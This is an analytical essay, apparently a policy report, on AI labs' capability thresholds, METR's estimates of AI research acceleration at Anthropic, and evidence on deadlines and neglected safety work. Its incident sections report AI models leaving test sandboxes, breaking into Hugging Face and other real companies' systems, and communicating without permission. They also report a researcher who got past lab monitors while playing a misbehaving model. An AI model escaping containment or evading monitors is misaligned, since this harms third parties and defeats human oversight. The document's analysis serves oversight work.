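In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than 2, so the public statement was accurate, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic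 still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

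METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

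METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

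Outsiders could not have reached these results from the models Anthropic had released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone fit one sudden jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, and only the internal models make the faster trend clear. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

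Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first was about where the company's research was heading and the second was about a single model.

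### What meeting the threshold required

Anthropic plans security projects, record-keeping and behaviour tests, and it wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. The consequences did not include a pause, and much of the planned work was already among the company's goals with set dates.

Two duties do depend on the threshold: the outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and the promises to delay that depend on competitors' progress. Both may not have applied on November 10. The review is required once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the determination was about expected progress and did not name a model. The promises to delay cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have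 such a model too. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow.

Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, but outsiders could not tell whether this obliged it to do anything new. This uncertainty came from how Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, not from a weakness of thresholds in general. OpenAI slowed the development of Astra that summer because its framework attached a real consequence to the Critical level.

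### An early warning or one that others can check

This episode gives defenders of thresholds some support. Anthropic had published a number and a definition, so METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and object to how the company had described the result. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and argued publicly that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, four days before the company said so itself. If Anthropic had only promised to watch the pace of research carefully, METR and Cotra would have had much less basis for their arguments.

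The word "expect" in the definition was also useful because it meant Anthropic could act on a forecast. Benchmark scores lag behind progress, since the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it. A company that waits for several generations of scores to confirm a trend will act late.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the prospectus did not identify the models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. The earlier a trigger works, the more it has to depend on predictions, which are harder for outsiders to check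 than test results and which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

Even with forecasts, the decision may have come late. METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by July 15, nearly four months before November 10. At a pace of 81-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. METR's researchers mostly doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold so early, so this is a pessimistic case rather than the likely one.

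The range in METR's estimates is a more lasting problem for anyone who wants to plan back from a threshold. A safeguard that takes nine months needs a margin of about 6 if progress is 1.1 times its normal pace, and about 120 if it is 2.9 times. Even with eleven weeks, internal data and help from Anthropic's staff, METR could not narrow the range further without choosing between reasonable methods, so a company that set its safety margin in advance would be guessing.

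The threshold for automated research therefore worked fairly well as a question for public discussion but poorly as a trigger for action. Little depended on whether it had been crossed, so a late decision probably did limited harm. If crossing it had required a long pause, the delay would have mattered far more, and Anthropic would have been under much more pressure to conclude that, at 1.97, it had not reached the threshold of 2.

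A threshold for a narrower ability may be easier to use, as OpenAI's quick decision on Astra suggests. Companies can also set another threshold below the main one, so that work starts earlier. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with weaker requirements, might be sensible.

### Regular assessment needs measurement too

Companies that gave up on triggers and relied on duties that apply all the time would still need measurement, because many of those duties depend on it too. A company that has to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable must estimate the risk, and that estimate depends partly on what its models can do. The survey that METR criticised appeared in a regular Risk Report, which Anthropic had to publish whether or not it had crossed a threshold.

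Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests more regular measurement of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. The third is mostly a matter of accounting, but the other two involve some of the same judgements as the threshold, such as how to give credit for an idea that a researcher and a model worked out together.

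Small measurement errors matter less under regular assessment, where a company's duty grows with the risk, than under a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the difference between measuring 1.97 and 2.03 can decide whether a company owes a whole set of safeguards or none of them, while the same difference changes a graduated duty very little. Large errors are dangerous under either rule, because a company that underestimates its risk tenfold will do too little.

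Some duties make sense whatever the models can do, such as patching servers and keeping records of what AI agents have done, so a company can start on them without knowing whether progress has doubled. Good records also make thresholds easier to apply. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only because the company had kept benchmark scores for models it never released, and data on its staff and computing power going back to before the acceleration began.

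## Which safety work has no trigger, and is it neglected?

A capability threshold describes what one model can do. Most safety work without a trigger concerns something else, such as the company's computers, the place where it tests models, the people who use its products, or future models.

### What the thresholds leave out

Routine security includes patching computers, closing unused accounts and controlling who can reach which system. An employee with too much access is a danger however capable the newest model is, so the company can't use a test result to decide when to act. Thresholds still cover part of this work. OpenAI requires stronger security controls once a model reaches the High level in any of its three tracked areas, and one of the two parts of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers security. Anthropic covers much of the rest with a goal that has a target date. In October 2026 it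 added the physical security of data centres to that goal because it was building more of its own.

The isolation of test environments is hard to tie to a threshold because it is needed before developers know whether a model has crossed one. They test the model in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be cut off from everything else, and no extra protection is triggered until the results come in. Testers also switch off some of the usual safeguards to see everything the model can do. OpenAI's framework notes that a model that is very good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. But at the High level for hacking, the framework requires protections against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which does not clearly include testing.

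The thresholds once focused on public release and mostly didn't cover monitoring of models used inside the company. That has partly changed. The OpenAI rule just described covers large-scale internal use. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies, for now, mostly to systems inside AI companies. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. But Anthropic promises only to describe its monitoring and doesn't say how good it has to be.

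Incident response starts with an event, and a capability test can't predict when one will happen. Someone has to be on call, know which warnings matter and have the authority to stop a run. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents before the summer of 2026, in addition to its duty to report critical ones. Where the law requires more than Anthropic's RSP covers, Anthropic addresses it in separate documents.

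Companies reserve capability thresholds for catastrophes, so everyday harms to users fall outside them. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a tracked category, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that gradually worsens one teenager's unhappiness would not qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they deal with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

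Alignment research tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend. A threshold can require evidence that a model won't sabotage its developer, but it can't easily set a start date for the years of research that might produce such evidence. Anthropic had a dated goal for part of this work, built around the public document that describes how Claude should behave, but retired it in October 2026 while it considered which goals were most useful for alignment. It kept only a promise to keep the document up to date. Anthropic still does the research, so the missing goal is weak evidence of neglect.

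### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best outside view of how companies monitor their own AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

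METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort by a company to find it and shut it down. METR expected that within months such deployments would become substantially harder to stop.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Since companies can read a model's reasoning in much the same way, METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

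This is evidence of uneven work, but it can't show whether any company put too little into monitoring compared with triggered work. METR also designed the pilot in ways that protected the companies. They could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, and could redact or anonymise what they shared. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

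### The test environments that failed

METR published its findings in May. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident.

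OpenAI had tools that could have warned it in time. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated monitors were already reading models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI had not extended them to these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The models in the tests also lacked the protections that customers' versions have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure.

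People had also noticed some of the danger. In late May, one team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which the security team treated as a security incident. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' unauthorised communication was. They fixed the problems they could see, and testing resumed within days. A clear rule about whom to tell and who could stop a test would have taken very little effort. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

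Another unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox that month and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A day before announcing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The runs took place in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed any of them until late July. In the worst case, a model gained access to a database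 with several hundred rows of real data.

The missing precautions were a check of the internet connection before testing, and live monitoring. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, but the problem occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Checking the connection beforehand takes less work and could have prevented all six.

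Meta's model had broken into an outside system in similar circumstances, also during a test with Irregular. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, was surprised that companies that had tested agents for so long were not watching them in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The tests targeted a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the test machines were meant to be offline. Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Google learned of this in late July but did not disclose it publicly until September, because it thought disclosure was not required (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*).

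Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular traced breaches at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to the same issue, so these should not be counted as four independent failures. (These OpenAI breaches were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.) Constantin therefore sees mainly a problem with one supplier. That fairly explains how the machines came to be online, but the companies were responsible for checking their supplier's work, and Anthropic accepts that it should have done more.

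Isolation also doesn't help when testers want the model to be online. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

### Harm to ordinary users

OpenAI's handling of persuasion tests the charge of neglect differently, because the company removed the category from its framework. In April 2025 it stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Persuasion fits the new criteria badly because the harm usually builds slowly and is hard to measure. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats, such as models that evade safeguards,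 while others were concerned about it.

In 2026, US states began suing OpenAI over harm to users. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. They allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on rules for every company, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

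Even if the allegations are true, keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented the harm. The old rules let OpenAI release a model if its risk was medium or lower, so the persuasion category did not hold back any model at that level. The category also measured how well a model changes people's minds, and a model that does this poorly can still do great damage by agreeing with someone who is already deluded. By removing the category, OpenAI gave up a regular measurement and a possible limit on later models.

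A more plausible charge is that the framework drew attention away from safety work that has no trigger. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. The high bar is reasonable if that other work had enough people. If it didn't, the company's best-known safety document did little to protect users, because it was never meant for that purpose.

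### Did thresholds cause the gaps?

The incidents show that companies left important work undone. To blame thresholds, one also has to show that companies would have done more of this work without them.

The most direct evidence is Karnofsky's testimony that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from basic security. OpenAI's case adds some evidence, because the company had underestimated a model's abilities and was not running the monitors on it. People who are used to matching precautions to capability might be expected to make this sort of mistake. But a company with no formal thresholds could also have made it, since anyone with limited computing power will want to monitor the most dangerous models first.

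Thresholds may also have contributed by creating a demand for dangerous tests. OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it removes protections to get accurate results. This gave its staff a strong reason to care about the score and less reason to care about the environment where the test ran. But Anthropic also ran an enormous number of hacking tests, and hacking is not among the four thresholds in its policy. Companies have many reasons to measure what their models can do, including to help sell them.

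Haste explains some of the failures at least as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. These environments are the tasks models practise on, and flawed ones can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flagged some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

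Commercial pressure is harder to separate from the effect of thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges in its RSP that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This pressure would exist without a threshold, but a threshold can protect the safeguards a launch depends on and leave other safety work more exposed to the pressure.

Some of the work was also difficult. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July breach, but the models got out through flaws nobody knew about. Difficulty is a poor excuse for failing to check whether a computer is connected to the internet, or for missing a warning that a colleague had seen weeks earlier.

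The best evidence against the charge of neglect is the amount of safety work Anthropic did without a trigger, before the incidents came to light. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic also stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. In that time it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those environments before using them again.

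No threshold required any of this work, although the new Mythos model's abilities were one reason for the security effort. The effort was large and well staffed, but by Anthropic's own account it overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones, where Claude was breaking into real systems. Anthropic's explanation is that a test with only fictional targets can look harmless. More staff might not have corrected this failure to see the danger.

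Companies have also delayed profitable work for safety reasons outside their thresholds. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying in November that Anthropic had delayed some model launches because its misuse filters were not good enough, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The company was worried partly about hacking, for which it has no threshold. At OpenAI, a threshold seems to have helped safety work it didn't cover. OpenAI attributed its new urgency about monitoring and containment to the Hugging Face breach and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

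There is strong evidence that companies neglected the safety of their own tests, but only weak evidence that thresholds were the cause. All four companies had thresholds, so there is no similar company without them to compare them with. The incidents also came to light when models were becoming much better at hacking, which would have exposed careless testing under any policy.

### The comparison that would settle it

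A better test would count the staff, money and delays for triggered and untriggered work at the same company, before and after it adopted a threshold. It would also compare that company with a similar one that adopted no threshold in the same period, because safety teams change for other reasons too. The numbers below are invented.

| Safety staff working on | New threshold: before | New threshold: a year later | No threshold: before | No threshold: a year later |
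|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards the threshold calls for | 10 | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Everything else | 30 | 24 | 30 | 28 |

Other work lost six people at the company with the new threshold and two at the other company, so the threshold accounts for about four of the six. By the same calculation, it added 18 people to the safeguards it requires. In this example, the threshold did draw people away from other work, as its critics say, but its defenders are right that it greatly increased safety work overall. Whether the trade was worthwhile would depend on what the four people had been doing.

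Staff numbers alone could be misleading. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses a large share of computing power, which would show up in a budget but not in a headcount. Delays might be the most revealing measure. A company could calculate how long known security flaws went unfixed before and after it committed to ASL-3, or count how often managers postponed each kind of project to help the other. Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to put its broad security programme first is one published example.

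The study would have to deal with work that belongs in both rows, such as anti-theft controls that also protect ordinary systems. Managers would have a reason to call their projects threshold work if that helped them get staff, so an outsider should sort the projects, using the same rules for both periods. Timing is also a problem, because companies tend to adopt thresholds when they expect more dangerous models, and that expectation alone might lead them to move staff.

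Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite is a partial test of whether binding thresholds crowd out other safety work. If they do, that work should have grown once the company loosened them, and the big security effort did begin less than two months later. But the new model, Mythos, arrived at about the same time, and Anthropic gives both Mythos and the company's growing use of AI agents as reasons for the effort. Staffing records from before and after February might help separate these causes.

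Anthropic's RSP and Roadmap contain no such breakdown, and neither do the two companies' accounts of the summer's incidents. The closest is Anthropic's figure of roughly 150 engineers, but the company does not say how many people already worked on security, how long the engineers stayed, or how many had worked on ASL-3. OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the breach, but gives no number. The information probably exists, since METR used Anthropic's staffing data that autumn to study the pace of the company's research. An evaluator with the same access could ask which safety projects gained or lost people after each threshold.

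## What deadlines do to the amount and quality of work

Without staffing figures from AI companies, the closest measurements come from other workplaces. Researchers there have studied how deadlines affect the amount and quality of people's work, and what happens to work that has no deadline. Some of this evidence applies to triggered safeguards and dated goals, which companies also have to finish in time.

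### Whether deadlines get work done

For two decades, the best-known evidence for deadlines came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In its classroom study, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One section, with 48 students, had fixed, evenly spaced due dates. The 51 students in the other section chose their own dates, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They had nothing to gain from choosing early dates, since nobody would get feedback before the end of the course. Even so, only 27% chose the last day for all three papers.

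The students with fixed dates averaged 88.76 on their papers, against 85.67 for the students who chose their own. They also did better on a final project that was due on the same day for everyone (86 against 77). When Ariely and Wertenbroch looked only at students whose dates were evenly spaced, the gap in paper grades shrank by 59%, so the spacing seems to have mattered more than who chose the dates. But they assigned whole sections to each condition, not individual students, so other differences between the sections may have contributed.

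In their second study, a proper experiment, sixty students proofread three long, meaningless texts, each containing 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents per error found and lost $1 per day late. One group had to hand in one text a week, another all three after three weeks, and a third chose its own dates. The weekly group found the most errors and the group with a single final deadline found the fewest. People often cite this result to show that imposed deadlines work best.

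The proofreading result has not held up. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (July 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the deadlines made almost no difference. According to its 2024 draft, the researchers recruited 120 people, twice as many as in the original study, and doubled the pay, but 51 never submitted even the first text. All 60 people in the original study had finished everything.

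The draft also points out oddities in the original data, which Ariely had supplied in 2006. Someone who finds many errors in one text will probably find many in the next. In the replication, the correlation between errors found in different texts was always at least 0.82, but in the original data it ranged from -0.21 to 0.48. People also tend to round when they estimate how long a task took. In the replication, 145 of 162 estimates ended in a 0 or a 5, compared with 38 of 180 in the original. The draft doesn't explain these differences. Its authors accept that two decades and a switch to online work may have changed the result, though they consider their changes to the design minor.

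Deadlines can even reduce the amount of work people finish. The draft describes an experiment by Bisin and Hyndman (2020), who used a task that gave no credit for partial work and allowed no late submissions. People with deadlines did worse, apparently because they put off starting until the deadline was near and then found the task harder than they had expected. Some safeguards are more like this task than like proofreading. If a company disconnects its test machines from the internet but misses one connection, a model may still get out.

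### Short, long and missing deadlines

A distant deadline may be worse than no deadline. For *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (2021), Knowles, Servátka and colleagues wrote to 3,276 people on New Zealand's electoral roll and asked each to complete a five-minute online survey. The researchers would give $10 to charity for each person who did. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third about a month, and the rest none.

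| Deadline | Replies in the first three days | All replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 34 | 70 | 6.59% |
| One month | 21 | 59 | 5.53% |
| None | 41 | 89 | 8.32% |

Knowles and colleagues suggest that a one-month deadline made people feel they could put the survey off, and they then forgot about it. Without a deadline, many people replied immediately. The one-week and one-month groups differed by only 11 replies, out of more than 1,000 letters in each group, which could easily be chance. The 30-reply difference between the one-month and no-deadline groups is less likely to be chance.

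But an older experiment found that having no deadline had the opposite effect. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Knowles and colleagues report that 60% returned it when they had five days, 42% when they had three weeks, and 25% when they had no deadline. One possible reason is that the students were earning money for themselves, while the New Zealanders were doing a favour. On this evidence, having no deadline could make safety work either more or less likely to get done.

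Reminders may provide much of the benefit of a short deadline. Knowles and colleagues also describe an experiment by Taubinsky (2014), in which shortening a deadline from 21 days to two raised the share of people who completed a survey from 42% to 59%. Reminders added 31 percentage points under the long deadline and 15 under the short one, which would bring both groups to just under 75%. If people fail to do tasks mostly because they forget them, a company could protect its routine security work by reviewing unfixed flaws weekly instead of setting an artificial due date for each one.

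These experiments involve small tasks that one person can finish alone. Connie Gersick (1988), in *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, observed every meeting of eight real project teams, including groups of students, hospital administrators and bank staff. Their projects lasted from about a week to six months. Each team settled on an approach almost immediately and kept to it for half the project, even if it wasn't working. Around the midpoint, the members noticed how much time they had used, dropped old ideas, sought outside advice and changed direction. The change came halfway through both short and long projects, so its timing seems to have depended on the deadline rather than on how much work the team had done.

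Gersick studied only eight teams, all with deadlines, and did not test whether the midpoint change made their work better. But if her finding applies to safety teams, a company that moves a deadline back may also delay the moment when the team reconsiders a bad plan. A team waiting for a capability threshold has the added problem of not knowing when the halfway point is.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

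The evidence on quality comes from larger datasets and real decisions. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for promising quick decisions. It aims to decide on 90% of applications by a set deadline, which is now ten months for most new drugs. If it had missed its targets, it could have lost the fees, which paid for many of its reviewers.

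*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals from 1950 to 2008. For urgent drugs, which have a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had fallen by a factor of about twelve. Approvals had not clustered in this way before the deadlines existed.

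In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already examined whether these last-minute approvals were less safe. They found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or had to carry the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA disputed the data. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug evaluation, also rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety, saying the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88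 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections can noticeably change the result. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and involve drugs that are riskier from the start. In that case, drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the later and larger study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that it contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they dealt with both problems, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. Another study by FDA staff, reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found that how close an approval came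 to the deadline did not predict which of more than 200 drugs would be withdrawn or need the strongest warning.

Research from outside Carpenter's team supports his findings. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports on a study that followed 222 drugs, approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost twelve years. Drugs approved close to the deadline had more safety problems. The study also counted less serious FDA safety announcements, so it had many more events to analyse.

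Deadlines that nobody imposes seem to have a similar effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December than in any other month, although they have no year-end quota. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to finish pending work before the new year.

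Drugs approved just before a deadline were probably somewhat less safe, but nobody has shown convincingly how much less. Faster approval gets useful drugs to patients sooner, so a drug deadline can do more good than harm even if it makes some decisions worse. A company's deadline for safety testing is harder to defend this way, because the main benefit of finishing early is often an earlier product launch.

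### Year-end spending and patent examiners

Government buyers rush because US agencies usually lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the budget year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. They also found that, among several hundred large computer projects, those that began in the last week had markedly worse quality ratings.

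The Department of Justice could carry over unspent money for computer projects. Its spending on them rose less in the last week of the budget year, and the projects were not noticeably worse. This comparison involves just one department, but it suggests that the expiry date caused much of the waste. It also suggests letting safety teams keep extra staff and computing power past the day a safeguard is due, so that they have less reason to use them up quickly and more time to finish properly.

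Patent examiners have tight time allowances and regular deadlines. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners as they were promoted. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets for an application by roughly 10 to 15%. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents were below average in quality. Because Frakes and Wasserman compared the same people before and after, differences in talent between examiners can't explain the result, though experience might explain some of it.

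In a second study, *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners finished nearly half of their first reports just before a deadline. The rushed reports often needed correcting in later rounds of review, so the main harm was delay.

A fixed deadline is more dangerous for safeguards that a company has only one chance to get right than for those it can fix later, and this difference can help the company decide which ones to rush. If it releases a model with a mediocre misuse filter, it can fix the problem by improving the filter the following week, as long as nobody has done serious harm in the meantime. But if thieves copy the model's weights because the company rushed its security, no later correction will get them back.

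### Choosing the urgent task

The evidence so far concerns work that has a deadline, but in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee (2018) studied what people neglect when another task seems more urgent. In the first of their five experiments, 124 students chose between two short writing tasks that took the same time but paid different amounts. When both offers were open for the same period, 13% chose the lower-paid task. When the lower-paid offer was about to expire, 31% chose it, although they had plenty of time to do the better-paid one.

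Most students still chose the better task. The effect was stronger for people who thought of themselves as busy, and largely disappeared when the researchers drew people's attention to the payoffs as they chose. Staff at AI companies are busy, but their payoffs are much harder to compare than two small rewards. A manager may not know whether finishing a filter by Friday will prevent more harm than patching servers. The experiments also involved individuals with little at stake, so they can't show how a company assigns its staff.

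Before moving people from routine security work to a safeguard that is due soon, a manager could take the simple precaution of writing down how much risk each piece of work would remove. If the routine work would remove more, the manager would need a reason other than the deadline to justify the move.

### How cutting prevention makes targets harder to meet

A company that keeps neglecting prevention may end up getting less done overall. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001) explain why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, which draws on case studies of manufacturers and other industrial firms. They describe a feedback loop that they call the capability trap:

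1. Output falls short of a target, so managers press staff to produce more.
2. Staff are already working long hours, so they take time from maintenance, training and improvement.
3. Output rises immediately, because the equipment is still in good condition.
4. After a delay, the equipment breaks down more often, and each hour of work produces less.
5. Output falls short again, so managers press harder and staff cut prevention further.

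The delay between the third and fourth steps makes the trap hard to see. Managers see pressure raise output within days. When it falls months later, they tend to blame the staff for slacking and apply more pressure.

Suppose a security team has 100 working days a month. It normally spends 80 of them fixing reported flaws, at one flaw a day, and 20 on prevention, such as improving its tools. Managers then raise the target from 80 fixes a month to 90. Each of the 20 prevention days that the team skips lowers its output the next month by 0.005 fixes a day. All the numbers are invented.

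| Month | Days on fixes | Days on prevention | Fixes per day | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new target | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 80 |
| First | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |
| Second | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 90 |
| Third | 100 | 0 | 0.88 | 88 |
| Fourth | 100 | 0 | 0.78 | 78 |

The team meets its target for two months. By the fourth month, it spends all its time fixing flaws and fixes fewer than it did at the start. If it goes back to 20 days of prevention in the fifth month, it will fix only about 54 flaws, because its speed has dropped again and prevention leaves 80 days for fixing. Repenning and Sterman stress that performance usually has to get worse before it gets better, which is why firms so often give up on improvement programmes.

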